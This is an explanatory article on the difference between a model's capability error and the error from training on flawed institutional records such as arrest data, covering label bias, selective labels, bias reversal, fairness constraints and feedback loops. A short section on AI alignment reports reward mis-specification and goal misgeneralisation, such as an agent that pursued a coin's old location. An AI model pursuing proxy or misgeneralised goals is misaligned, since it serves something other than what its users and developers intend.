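# Capability errors and target-specification errors in AI systems trained on institutional records

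## Two ways an AI system can be wrong

Courts, tax authorities, hospitals and welfare agencies use AI systems to predict, for example, whether a defendant will commit a crime while awaiting trial, whether a taxpayer owes more than the return shows, or how much care a patient will need. Developers build these systems from past cases. They give a learning algorithm a description of each case and a label, which is the outcome someone recorded, and the algorithm fits a model that reproduces the labels as closely as it can. The organisation then runs the model on new cases and acts on the output.

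The model may reproduce the labels badly, or it may reproduce them very well when they stand for something other than what the organisation wants to know.

Arrest records are a familiar example. A US judge who is deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person will commit a crime. Nobody has a list of all the crimes people commit, so developers use arrests. *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), a coding guide for a risk tool that many US courts use, lists "new criminal activity" among the outcomes and defines it as an arrest, during pretrial release, for an offence that could carry jail or prison. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), now calls the outcome "new criminal arrest". The new name is more accurate, but the judge still wants to know whether the defendant will commit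 a crime, so the gap between arrest and offending remains when the judge interprets the score.

The *intended target* is what the people using a system want it to find or predict, in this case offending. The *recorded target* is the quantity in the data that developers train the system to predict or match, in this case arrests. *Capability error* is the gap between the system's output and the recorded target. *Target-specification error* is the gap between the recorded target and the intended target.

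Suppose a city has two districts, and half of the released defendants in each commit an offence before trial. Police arrest 60% of those offenders in the heavily patrolled district and 20% in the lightly patrolled one, so 30% of defendants in the first district are arrested again, compared with 10% in the second. A model that predicts these arrest rates perfectly has no capability error, and it will score the two groups at 30% and 10%. The whole difference between the scores is target-specification error, because the two groups offend equally often.

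Ordinary testing would not reveal this. Developers usually train the model on some of the past cases, then compare its predictions with the labels on the cases they held back. This catches a model that has only memorised its training cases. But the held-back labels come from the same police files as the training labels, so the test measures only capability error. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, treat this as a problem of validity, meaning how far an evaluation on stand-in outcomes captures what people want to know about a system. Tests for unfairness often have the same weakness. According to Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, most research on racial bias in these tools effectively treats arrests as an unbiased measure of offending.

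In an experiment, researchers can get around the difficulty by deliberately introducing errors into the labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) flip a chosen share of one group's training labels and leave the test labels unchanged to measure the effect. The method depends on the original labels being correct. One of their datasets, Compas, takes its recidivism outcome from criminal records, so its test labels are free of the bias the researchers added but still contain any bias already in those records.

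### Tal's criticism of label-matching

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, the philosopher of science Eran Tal (2023) calls the usual way of measuring accuracy the "label-matching" conception. On this conception, a model is accurate to the extent that its predictions match the labels in a reliable and representative dataset. Its merit is simplicity, since an engineer can count matches without knowing any medicine. Tal objects that labels can be recorded without error and still measure a different quantity from the one a doctor needs. He uses the term *target specification bias* for the mismatch between the target as decision makers define it and the target as the labels measure it.

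His main example dates from 1995. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team developing software to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to follow up as outpatients. The labels were records of which patients had died. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well. Its AUC was 0.86, which means that 86% of the time it gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. But a second algorithm, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

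The likely reason, according to doctors, was that they gave pneumonia patients with asthma more care, often sending them straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of pneumonia patients overall. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used the predictions to allocate beds would have given patients with asthma low priority and withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of dying if everyone received the same treatment. No hospital has a record of that, because patients did not all receive the same treatment.

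*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) expresses the same difference in symbols. Let X stand for the recorded features of a person, T for whether the organisation intervened (1) or not (0), and Y for the outcome on file. A model trained on all past cases estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under the organisation's past mix of decisions. Someone deciding whether to intervene needs E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome the person would have without intervention. Y(0) equals Y for people with T = 0 and is unknown for everyone else.

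One remedy is to train only on the cases with T = 0, but this requires two assumptions. Among people with the same features, the past decision to intervene must have been unrelated to how they would have fared without the intervention. And for every combination of features, some people must have gone without it. The pneumonia case may well violate the second assumption, because if doctors treated nearly all asthmatics aggressively, the model would have few untreated ones to learn from.

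More data of the same kind does not help either. Tal compares target specification bias to systematic error in measurement, which stays the same however often one repeats the measurement. Another thousand patients from the same hospital would have shown the same low death rate among asthmatics, because the doctors would have treated them in the same way. Nor, he argues, would different labels, another measure of fit or a generic fairness criterion have exposed the mistake. It was exposed when doctors who knew how they treated their patients saw a set of rules that people could read. Tal's model for doing better is the atomic clock. Physicists judge a clock's accuracy by estimating how far it departs from the definition of the second, not by whether it agrees with another clock. That definition assumes a caesium atom free of all disturbance, a condition no laboratory can achieve.

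Target-specification error depends on both the model and its use, so the same model can have none for one purpose and a great deal for another. A hospital that wanted to forecast next winter's pneumonia deaths could use Caruana's network without modification if its treatment practices stayed the same. A county planning jail space may want to predict arrests themselves. These cases partly support the objection that machine learning was not designed to predict imaginary scenarios, and that a model which fits the real world should be called accurate. Tal answers that this objection confuses the labels one would ideally collect with the variable one wants to know.

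Tal's own term is somewhat narrower than target-specification error. It excludes recording mistakes, inaccurate diagnostic tests and unrepresentative samples, and covers only the difference between the best labels anyone could collect and the variable that decision makers care about. Target-specification error covers the whole difference between the number in the database and what the user wants to know. All of that difference affects whoever acts on the score, although how to correct it depends a good deal on its source.

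### How an institutional record comes about

An *institutional record* is data that an organisation produces in the course of its own decisions. Sociologists of crime were arguing about such records long before anyone trained a model on them. In *Criminal Statistics*, Wheeler (1967) argued that a crime rate results from the interaction of the offender, the citizens who may suffer or report the offence, and the police, and does not passively register what criminals do. He saw differences among citizens and among police forces as part of what the figures reflect, and he wanted researchers to explain those differences instead of dismissing them as unreliability.

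Police decide which offences to pursue. Wheeler noted that the same force may crack down on narcotics while tolerating organised prostitution, though both are illegal. He also recalled an argument by Ronald Beattie, who had studied American crime statistics, that the high number of known offences in Los Angeles was due to an efficient police department and was a poor measure of how law-abiding the residents were.

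Which crimes the police notice depends heavily on who calls them. US victims reported almost half of violent victimisations to the police in 2024, according to *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' summary of a national survey that asks people directly about crimes against them. The share was 73% for robbery, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. Police files therefore overstate robbery relative to sexual assault even before any officer has exercised judgement.

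Wheeler reported that police officers in Philadelphia considered the type of offence, the complainant's attitude, the young person's family situation and any previous contacts with the police when deciding whether to arrest or merely report a juvenile. Two boys who had done the same thing could therefore have different records, and the earlier record helped to determine the later one. Courts and prosecutors alter the files further. In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963), Kitsuse and Cicourel pointed to offenders whom officials never process despite knowing of their guilt, and to offences that officials relabel as part of a deal. They concluded that official rates must be explained by the activities of the organisations that compile them.

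A developer can often choose between arrests, charges and convictions as the label. Wheeler cites the criminologist Thorsten Sellin's rule that a crime figure loses value as an index with each procedural step away from the crime. He accepts the rule but adds that the largest gap is probably between the crime and the first official step. If he is right, choosing an early stage helps less than a developer might hope. Records also differ in quality because the law defines some offences more loosely than others, which leaves more to the official's judgment. Wheeler grants that criminal statutes define burglary or arson in detail, whereas the legal definitions of delinquency were so loose that they covered almost any juvenile trouble-making.

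Much the same happens outside policing. A tax authority chooses which returns to audit, and its auditors find some of the problems in them and record an adjustment. Welfare investigators choose whom to visit, and what they report depends on what they were looking for.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

*Label bias* is a systematic difference between the recorded target and the intended target. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the examples of using arrests to measure criminal behaviour and medical spending to measure medical need. Random errors are much less of a worry because they mostly average out in a large dataset, as they would if clerks mistyped one arrest in a hundred at random. More data would not correct the higher risk scores that residents of a district receive because police patrol it more heavily.

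*Selective labels* arise when an organisation knows the outcome only for the people it chose to stop, search, audit or investigate, or to whom it gave the chance to succeed or fail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the problem while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. If the model would have refused an applicant whom the loan officers had approved, he could look up whether the borrower repaid, but if it would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no loan to check. Similarly, a bail tool that predicts missed court dates and new crimes can learn only from people whom judges released because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date and has little opportunity to commit a new crime.

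The two problems need different remedies. A lender can correct for selective labels by granting some loans at random and waiting to see who repays. A court could also fill in its missing outcomes by releasing some defendants at random, but those outcomes would be arrests, so the label bias would be as large as before.

Arrest data make capability errors and target-specification errors hard to tell apart. If nobody audited a tax return, an analyst can see that the audit result is missing. But a person who offends without being caught has the same clean record as someone who did nothing, so the missing observation becomes a wrong label. Whether anyone can check the label depends on the target. Liu and colleagues regard true criminal behaviour as fundamentally unobservable, whereas an organisation could measure detailed health needs with enough effort.

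### The same distinction in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers often train a system with a reward, a number that scores its behaviour, and they can get the reward wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls this reward mis-specification. It explains that people cannot formalise their values precisely, so they reward proxy goals that can differ from what they care about. This is a target-specification error, with the reward taking the place of the arrest record. A system that pursues its reward badly has a capability error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says analysts must diagnose whether a failure came from specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these before they blame the objective. The parallel with institutional records is closest when developers estimate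 the reward from past human decisions instead of writing it by hand.

A system can also learn a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This third failure, called goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the reward is exactly right, so it is separate from the faults of institutional records.

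### When a closer match does more harm

In the city with two districts, a cruder model that ignored where people live would score every defendant at 20%. Its arrest predictions would be off by ten percentage points in each district, but it would lead to better treatment of defendants than a perfect predictor of arrests, because it gives equal scores to groups that offend equally often. A judge who relied on the perfect predictor would detain people from the heavily patrolled district first.

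The result reverses under different policing. If police arrested 40% of offenders in both districts, whoever they were, and arrested nobody else, arrests would still understate offending, but in the same proportion for everyone. Any information that improved predictions of arrest would then also improve the ranking of defendants by their risk of offending. Most real records presumably fall between these extremes, with labels that reflect partly what people did and partly what the agency did. Matching a flawed target more closely may therefore increase harm or reduce it, depending on how the records were made. The effect may not stay the same for long if the agency also uses the scores to decide where to look next, because this creates a feedback loop that changes the records.

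## What can be proved about learning from a biased record

Whether a closer match to the record does good or harm is partly a question of arithmetic. Write Y for the intended target, Y′ for the recorded target and f for the system's prediction. The prediction misses the intended target by f − Y, which is the sum of f − Y′ and Y′ − Y. Squaring this sum and averaging over all cases gives

E(f − Y)² = E(f − Y′)² + E(Y′ − Y)² + 2E[(f − Y′)(Y′ − Y)]

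where E stands for the average. The left-hand side is the error that users care about. On the right, E(f − Y′)² measures capability error, which ordinary testing can estimate, and E(Y′ − Y)² measures target-specification error, which no change to the model can reduce. The remaining part is the cross term. It is negative when capability error and target-specification error point in opposite directions and partly cancel, and positive when they point the same way.

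Suppose district A has 50% of a city's crime but only 30% of its recorded crime, because police patrol it lightly. A model puts the district's share at 42%, and further training lowers its prediction to 31%.

| Prediction | Squared error against the record | Squared error of the record itself | Cross term | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.0144 | 0.0400 | −0.0480 | 0.0064 |
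| 31% | 0.0001 | 0.0400 | −0.0040 | 0.0361 |

The retrained model matches the record almost perfectly, but its squared error against the true share is more than five times what it was before retraining. The record understates the true share by 20 percentage points. The old model overestimated the recorded share by 12 points, which offset more than half of that shortfall, and retraining removed the overestimate.

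The same training would have helped a model that started from a different prediction. A model that predicted 10% would get closer to the truth by moving to 29%, and so would a model that moved from 80% to 60%. Training starts to do harm once the prediction lies between the true value and the recorded one, because every further step towards the record then moves it away from the truth. A developer who has only the record cannot tell when this happens.

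Real systems make many predictions at once, so it matters where the errors fall. Let b(X) be the average amount by which the record overstates the target, Y′ − Y, among people with features X. When model g replaces model f, the change in squared error against the truth equals the change in squared error against the record plus 2E[(g − f)b]. The new model increases the error against the truth if it raises predictions for people whose records overstate the target, or lowers them for people whose records understate it, by enough to outweigh its better fit to the record. In district A, the prediction fell by 0.11 where the record was 0.20 too low. This adds 0.044 to the error, while the better fit subtracts only 0.0143.

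If recording errors average out to zero for every combination of features, b is zero everywhere, and any improvement in predicting the record is an equal improvement in predicting the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a similar result for the case where the recorded target differs from the intended target only by independent random noise. Giving a model more information then generally improves its predictions of both targets, so the usual advice to use all available data is sound.

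Yes-or-no records cannot quite meet that condition. An arrest record can be wrong only by being too low for an offender or too high for an innocent person, so the average error depends on how likely someone is to have offended. But if police miss the same proportion of offenders everywhere, the ranking of people is still correct, as it was in the two-district city under equal policing.

### When an extra feature makes predictions of offending worse

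Police miss a larger share of crime in some places than in others, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues study how this affects which features a model should use. They compare two models, each of which predicts arrests as well as its features allow. The simple model uses features X, such as age and past arrests, and the complex model adds a feature Z, such as the person's neighbourhood.

Their theorem gives the exact difference between the two models in squared error against offending. Let V be the amount by which adding Z reduces squared error against arrests. Let K be the average covariance between the complex model's prediction and offending among people who share the same X, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Adding Z then changes the squared error against offending by V − 2K. If arrests matched offending perfectly, K would equal V and adding Z would reduce the error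 by V. With label bias, K can be smaller, and adding Z increases the error if K is less than half of V, which is always the case when K is zero or negative. For a given K, the more Z improves predictions of arrests, the worse the complex model predicts offending.

A corollary covers the simpler case of a single extra feature that enters the model linearly. Dropping the feature improves predictions of offending if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is correlated with arrest but is either uncorrelated with offending or correlated with it in the opposite direction. Developers can calculate the correlation with arrest from their data, but they have to assume the correlation with offending.

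Among people with the same arrest record, heavier policing can go with less offending. Suppose two people have three past arrests each, and police make an arrest for one offence in two where the first person lives and one in ten where the second lives. Three arrests then suggest about six offences by the first person and thirty by the second. If neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, the first person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood predicts the arrests correctly but ranks the two people in the wrong order for risk of offending.

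Zanger-Tishler and colleagues first checked this reasoning in an artificial population with two periods, in which neighbourhood and behaviour both affected arrests. The model that included neighbourhood always predicted arrests better, but the model without it predicted behaviour better whenever neighbourhood had only a weak effect on behaviour. They also cite some evidence that real enforcement varies by neighbourhood. Research that used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding found that speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people sped.

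They then turned to 25,918 cases of people whom police in a large US county had arrested for felonies between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and number of past arrests, as many risk tools do, and the complex model added whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. The later arrests were real. Since nobody knew who had gone on to offend, the researchers simulated it, setting the log-odds of a new offence at

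−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. The number ρ is the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age and record. A 30-year-old with two past arrests would have a 43% chance of offending outside a heavily policed district. Inside one, the chance would be 31% if ρ were −0.5 and 55% if it were 0.5.

The simple model was better at telling simulated offenders from non-offenders when ρ was negative, and the complex model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. So the exercise turns a vague worry about biased data into a definite question about ρ, but it cannot supply the answer, because the same arrests are compatible with either sign. It also takes some things on trust. The researchers chose the weights on age and past arrests to resemble those that predict arrests, so in the simulation the record is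 roughly right about both. If police also treat young people more harshly than older people who behave the same way, the simulation would miss it. (The authors found a similar advantage for fewer features in health-care data that included a direct measure of need.)

The theorem gives a test for a feature but not a way to find the bad ones. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose a method in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* and try it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then corrupted them by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same amount from women's. They trained models on the corrupted scores using embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text.

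The models never received the applicant's gender as a feature, but given one man and one woman, a model could identify which was which from the embeddings 99.6% of the time. Isley and colleagues consider a bias that depends only on group, with an average bonus of b points for men and an equal penalty for women. They prove that this bias widens the gap between a model's predictions for the male and female versions of the same application by 2b times the difference between the versions in the apparent probability that the applicant is male. That difference was 0.91 in their data, so an average one-point bonus and penalty would widen the gap by about 1.8 points.

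Their remedy is to have experts list the criteria that ought to count, such as grades, coursework and work experience, and to have a language model score each application on several hundred of them. The final model uses only those scores as input. It selected classes with smaller disparities between groups and higher original scores than models trained on the embeddings did. The method assumes that the criteria cover what matters and reveal little about gender where gender is irrelevant, but the corrupted scores can't be used to confirm either assumption.

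Isley and colleagues also found that a model trained on the uncorrupted scores rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower on average, with a wide margin of error. They suggest that the embeddings omitted something relevant to admission and correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. A gap between groups can therefore appear even when the labels are right, so finding one does not establish label bias.

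### Bias reversal

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves that a model trained on the work of prejudiced officials can be biased in the opposite direction. In the paper's setup, police officers decide which pedestrians to search for contraband. An officer sees both recorded characteristics, such as age, time and place, and unrecorded ones, such as how the person behaves. The officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband reaches some threshold, and a prejudiced officer sets a lower threshold for Black people than for white people. A data scientist then trains a model to predict contraband from race and the recorded characteristics, using only the people whom officers searched, since nobody knows what the others were carrying.

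A small example shows the effect. Take Black and white pedestrians with identical recorded characteristics. Half of each group look nervous. Of the nervous people 40% carry contraband, and of the calm people 10% do, so 25% of each group carry it. Officers search white people whose risk is at least 30%, which means only the nervous ones. For Black people they lower the threshold to 10% and search everyone. The model's predictions then depend on what the data scientist asks it to predict:

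| What the model predicts | People in the training data | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband | Those searched | 40% | 25% |
| Being searched | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband found, with the unsearched counted as innocent | Everyone | 20% | 25% |

Suppose the police now search everyone whose predicted probability is at least 30%. If the model was trained to predict contraband using only the people officers had searched, the police will search all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. If the model was trained to predict the search itself, it inherits the officers' bias. It also does so if the data scientist fills in "no contraband" for everyone the officers did not search.

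The proof works the same way as the example. Let m be the average risk of people with a given race and set of recorded characteristics, and let u be the additional risk, positive or negative, that the officer sees in a particular person. The officer searches when m + u reaches the threshold, so the share of searched people with contraband is m plus the average of u above a cutoff. More prejudice against a group lowers its cutoff and adds people with lower values of u, so both the average and the model's prediction fall. Predictions for white people stay the same because their cutoff does not move. A lower cutoff also increases both the number of Black people searched and the number found with contraband, so models trained on either number become harsher.

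A lenient model is not necessarily accurate. In the example, the prediction for Black pedestrians is correct, and the one for white pedestrians is too high. In hiring, by contrast, a manager who is prejudiced against Black applicants sets them a higher bar, so those who are hired tend to have strengths that do not appear in the file. A model trained on their performance will overrate other Black applicants. The prejudice again makes the model favour the group, but here it does so by making the predictions less accurate. The theorem also compares only different degrees of prejudice. It does not show whether the model treats anyone fairly at a given degree.

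The result needs several assumptions. Officers must know something relevant that the data lack. Their prejudice must take the form of a lower threshold, and Rambachan and Roth accept that stereotypes, or worse judgement about one group than another, might change the result. Officers may make random mistakes, as long as the distribution of those mistakes meets a certain condition. The model must be able to use race, or other features must reveal it completely. If they reveal it only in part, the gap between groups can move in either direction. Search records must also be correct about whether the person had contraband. If officers planted evidence on Black suspects or overlooked what they found on white ones, this assumption would fail, and the files would not show it.

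Rambachan and Roth tested the theorem on data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which recorded over four million stops and more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only the stops that led to a search, so that the outcome was known for everyone. They used one part of these data to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband, based on the officer's stated reason for the stop and the recorded characteristics. In the rest, they treated searches of people whose estimated risk was below a chosen threshold as if they had never happened, and they hid the officer's reasons from the model. They varied the thresholds to raise the African American share of the remaining searches from 80% to 95%, always keeping half of all the searches.

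As the simulated officers became more prejudiced, the number of African Americans in the top half of predicted risk fell when the model learned from whether searched people had contraband, and rose under each of the other two methods. The experiment shows that the effect still occurs with real characteristics and an ordinary statistical model. It is weaker evidence about real officers, because the researchers imposed the threshold rule that the theorem assumes.

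Bias reversal is good evidence that prejudiced decisions do not always produce prejudiced models. How far it applies to institutional records depends on how the recorded target was produced. A lender that trains a model on repayment among its borrowers has selective labels, so reversal is possible. An arrest label is usually closer to the bottom row of the table, because a person the police never stopped is recorded as having committed no crime. Risk tools trained on arrests are therefore more likely to reproduce the pattern of policing than to reverse it.

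### Repairs that need no new measurements

Independent measurements cost more than records, so many researchers have tried to correct the bias with the records alone. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes reweighting the training data, but acknowledges that the relation between true and biased labels is generally unknown and that the true labels are hard to learn without further assumptions.

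In the city with two districts, the records show rearrest rates of 30% and 10%. An analyst who knew that police catch 60% of offenders in the first district and 20% in the second could divide each rate by the share caught and find that 50% of people offend in each district. An analyst who believed that police catch 40% of offenders everywhere would conclude that 75% offend in the first district and 25% in the second. Both accounts fit the records exactly, and more arrest data would not show which is correct.

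*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this correction. If α is the chance that the record shows the outcome when it did not occur, and β is the chance that the record misses it when it did, then someone whose true probability is p has a recorded probability of (1 − β)p + α(1 − p). With known error rates, one can solve for p. In practice, developers make this correction during training by changing the penalty on each prediction. Suppose the record misses 40% of true cases and contains no false ones. Let L₁ be the penalty a prediction would receive if the outcome occurred, and L₀ the penalty if it did not. The method uses a penalty of (L₁ − 0.4L₀)/0.6 when the record shows the outcome and L₀ when it does not. For a true case, the average penalty is 0.6 × (L₁ − 0.4L₀)/0.6 + 0.4 × L₀ = L₁, the same as with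 the correct label.

Their method also allows the error rates to depend on what the organisation did. For example, Guerdan and colleagues re-examined a system that used medical spending as a stand-in for need and found a false positive rate of 64% among patients in a special care programme and 37% among the others, probably because closer supervision costs money.

In a simulation with 60,000 cases, where the record missed 40% of true outcomes, a model that ignored the recording errors was right 51% of the time. A model that corrected for them reached 74% with the true error rates and 69% when it had to estimate them. A model trained directly on the true outcomes reached 77%. When the false positive and false negative rates were both 20%, the uncorrected model did slightly better than the corrected one (75% against 73%). There was little to correct in that case because equal error rates leave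 each person on the same side of a 50% cutoff.

Estimating the two error rates requires what Guerdan and colleagues call *anchor assumptions*. The analyst must know or assume the true probability of the outcome at two points. The false positive rate is the share of people recorded as having the outcome among those certain not to have it, and the false negative rate is the share recorded as not having it among those certain to have it. If another source gives the overall frequency of the outcome, that can replace either assumption.

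*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* reports what happens when an anchor is wrong. The researchers took data from two real trials, one of health insurance and one of job training, and introduced recording errors at known rates. The correction worked well when it used the true error rates, but badly when it assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome. In the health data, the highest estimated risk without treatment was about 85%, so this assumption would attribute the remaining 15 points to recording errors even if every record were correct. The researchers could discover this only because they had the true outcomes, which are not available where the method is meant to be used.

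The model of error is doubtful for arrests because it requires error rates to be the same for everyone who receives the same treatment, whatever their other characteristics, and police catch more offenders in some places than in others. Guerdan and colleagues mention that analysts can combine their method with corrections that differ by group, but they then need anchors for each group.

Other methods replace anchors with several flawed measurements of the same thing. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to recover each measurement's error rates if the measurements' errors are independent of one another, given the truth and the other relevant variables. This condition might hold for several unrelated AI systems that label the same documents. Arrests, charges and convictions would hardly meet it, since a person whom police never arrest will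 usually be missing from all three. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) relies on additional measurements that depend on the true outcome but are unaffected by the bias. This rules out another police file but might allow a survey of victims, though surveys have errors of their own.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) has the more modest aim of catching a bad model. The analyst tests whether the model's predictions match several reasonable stand-ins for the intended target better than they match something the model should not predict, such as race or a different outcome. A risk score that tracked patrol hours more closely than any measure of crime would fail. Passing proves less than failing, because the stand-ins may all share the same bias.

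### Fairness constraints as a repair

One proposal does not rely on error rates. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that a fairness constraint, which most people expect to reduce accuracy, can help a model recover the most accurate rule. The paper assumes that the labels are correct for a larger group A but biased for a smaller group B. A share of B's qualified members are labelled as unqualified, and some of B's members may be missing from the data.

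For example, suppose group B makes up a quarter of the applicants, and the best possible rule is right about 80% of people in either group. Suppose also that past reviewers marked 60% of B's qualified members as unqualified. Among the members of B whom the best rule would accept, 80% are qualified, but only 32% are labelled qualified, so a model that simply minimises its errors on these labels will reject everyone in B.

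Under an *equal opportunity* constraint, the model must accept the same share of the people labelled qualified in each group. A model that rejected all of B would then have to reject all of A too, and because A's labels are correct, this would add more errors than it removed. The best rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased data. The reviewers' mistakes fell at random on qualified members of B, so those still labelled qualified are a representative sample of all B's qualified members, and the best rule accepts the same share of both. Blum and Stangl prove that, among all rules that satisfy the constraint, the best rule makes the fewest errors on the biased labels, as long as B is not too large and outcomes are not too unpredictable. If B makes up a quarter of the population or less and the best rule errs on fewer than a third of people, the result holds however many of B's qualified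 members the reviewers mislabelled, provided they did not mislabel all of them.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in that setting, and extend the result to cases where some people are harder to predict than others. They also explain that so little information is enough because, in each form of bias they study, a person's probability of a positive label in the biased data rises with their true probability within each group. The biased data therefore still rank the members of a group correctly, and only the cutoff for each group needs correcting.

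Other constraints do not work as well. *Equalised odds* also requires the groups to have equal false positive rates. This excludes the best rule, because each qualified person mislabelled as unqualified counts as a false positive when the rule accepts them. Reweighting group B's positive labels until they are as common as group A's corrects for mislabelling alone or missing people alone, but can fail when both occur. In Blum and Stangl's example, a quarter of each group is qualified. Reviewers mislabel half of B's qualified members as unqualified, and two-thirds of B's unqualified members never enter the data. A quarter of B's records are then positive, the same as in A, so reweighting changes nothing and an analyst who compared the two rates would see no sign of bias.

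Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, find more generally that whether a fairness constraint still works on biased data depends on the kind of error. When earlier decision makers have overlooked qualified people in the disadvantaged group, equal opportunity still works, as does selecting the same share of each group, but equalising false positive rates does not. The constraints that work are different when the errors are in the features or in labels that favour the advantaged group. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, warn that carelessly imposing fairness on biased data can do at least as much harm as good.

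*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, supports the broader claim that biased test data can make a good repair look bad. It includes a dataset on school performance with one biased and one unbiased set of labels. When the researchers trained models on the biased labels and tested them on held-out biased labels, greater fairness came with lower accuracy. When they tested on the unbiased labels instead, accuracy rose with fairness, and the methods that had offered the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse.

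Blum and Stangl's theorem, however, depends on assumptions that the biased data cannot confirm. The two groups must have the same true rate of qualified people, and the best rule must be equally accurate for both. Blum and Stangl grant that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings, though they point to alleged crimes that occur at similar rates across groups with very different arrest rates. If the true rates do differ, the records look the same as they would if the rates were equal and the data had some amount of bias. The mislabelling must also be random within the disadvantaged group. If police overlook offenders more often on some streets than on others, two members of the same group with the same chance of offending can have different chances of arrest. The ranking within the group is then wrong as well, and a separate cutoff for each group will not correct it.

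*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (Liou, 2026), a poster at a symposium of the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from a similar picture but treats the amount of bias as uncertain. Its subtitle calls observed accuracy "the wrong target". It assumes that people and outcomes are drawn from an unbiased population, and that label errors then corrupt the outcomes at different rates for different groups. The method is *minimax*: it chooses the model whose worst result, across all the true populations that could have produced the data, is the least bad. Developers can compute the quantity to minimise from the biased data alone, because it equals the error on the observed labels minus a correction given by an explicit formula. In experiments on partly artificial data, the method improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased labels compared with ordinary training. But it still has to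 assume that the errors depend on group, and its guarantee covers only the populations that the analyst includes.

When the evidence doesn't support a single error rate, an analyst can try a range of them, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did with ρ. Suppose outside evidence suggests that police catch 60% of offenders in the heavily patrolled district and between 10% and 30% in the lightly patrolled one. The 10% rearrest rate recorded in the lightly patrolled district would then fit a true offending rate anywhere between 33% and 100%, compared with 50% in the heavily patrolled one. The analyst could not tell from the records which district has the higher offending rate. The share of offenders that police catch will also change whenever they move their patrols, so last year's error rate may not apply to this year's arrests.

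## Mathematical models of feedback between predictions and records

If a police force uses its records to decide where to patrol next, an error in those records may shrink, persist or grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies when each happens, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

In one urn model, an officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each past incident on file from A and a black ball for each one from B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols A if it was red or B if it was black. If 60% of the incidents on file come from A, the officer goes to A with probability 60%. The officer adds another ball of that day's colour only after finding a crime, so crimes in the area the officer did not visit add nothing to the urn.

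*Discovered incidents* are those that officers find where the system sends them, and *reported incidents* are those that the public reports. The simplest version of the model includes only discovered incidents. It also assumes that officers record incidents truthfully, so the chance of finding a crime on a visit equals the area's true crime rate.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. If a share x of the balls is red, the next ball to enter is red with probability x, so on average the share stays where it is instead of moving towards one half. Random changes in the share get smaller as the urn fills, and it eventually settles. The final share is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40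 black, the final share will usually be between 50% and 70% red. The officer could therefore patrol forever without learning that the crime rates are equal, but would find out by choosing each day's area with a coin toss.

*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) applies the same urn model to one person whom courts assess many times. Each high-risk rating makes the next one more likely, so two people who start out the same can end up with very different records.

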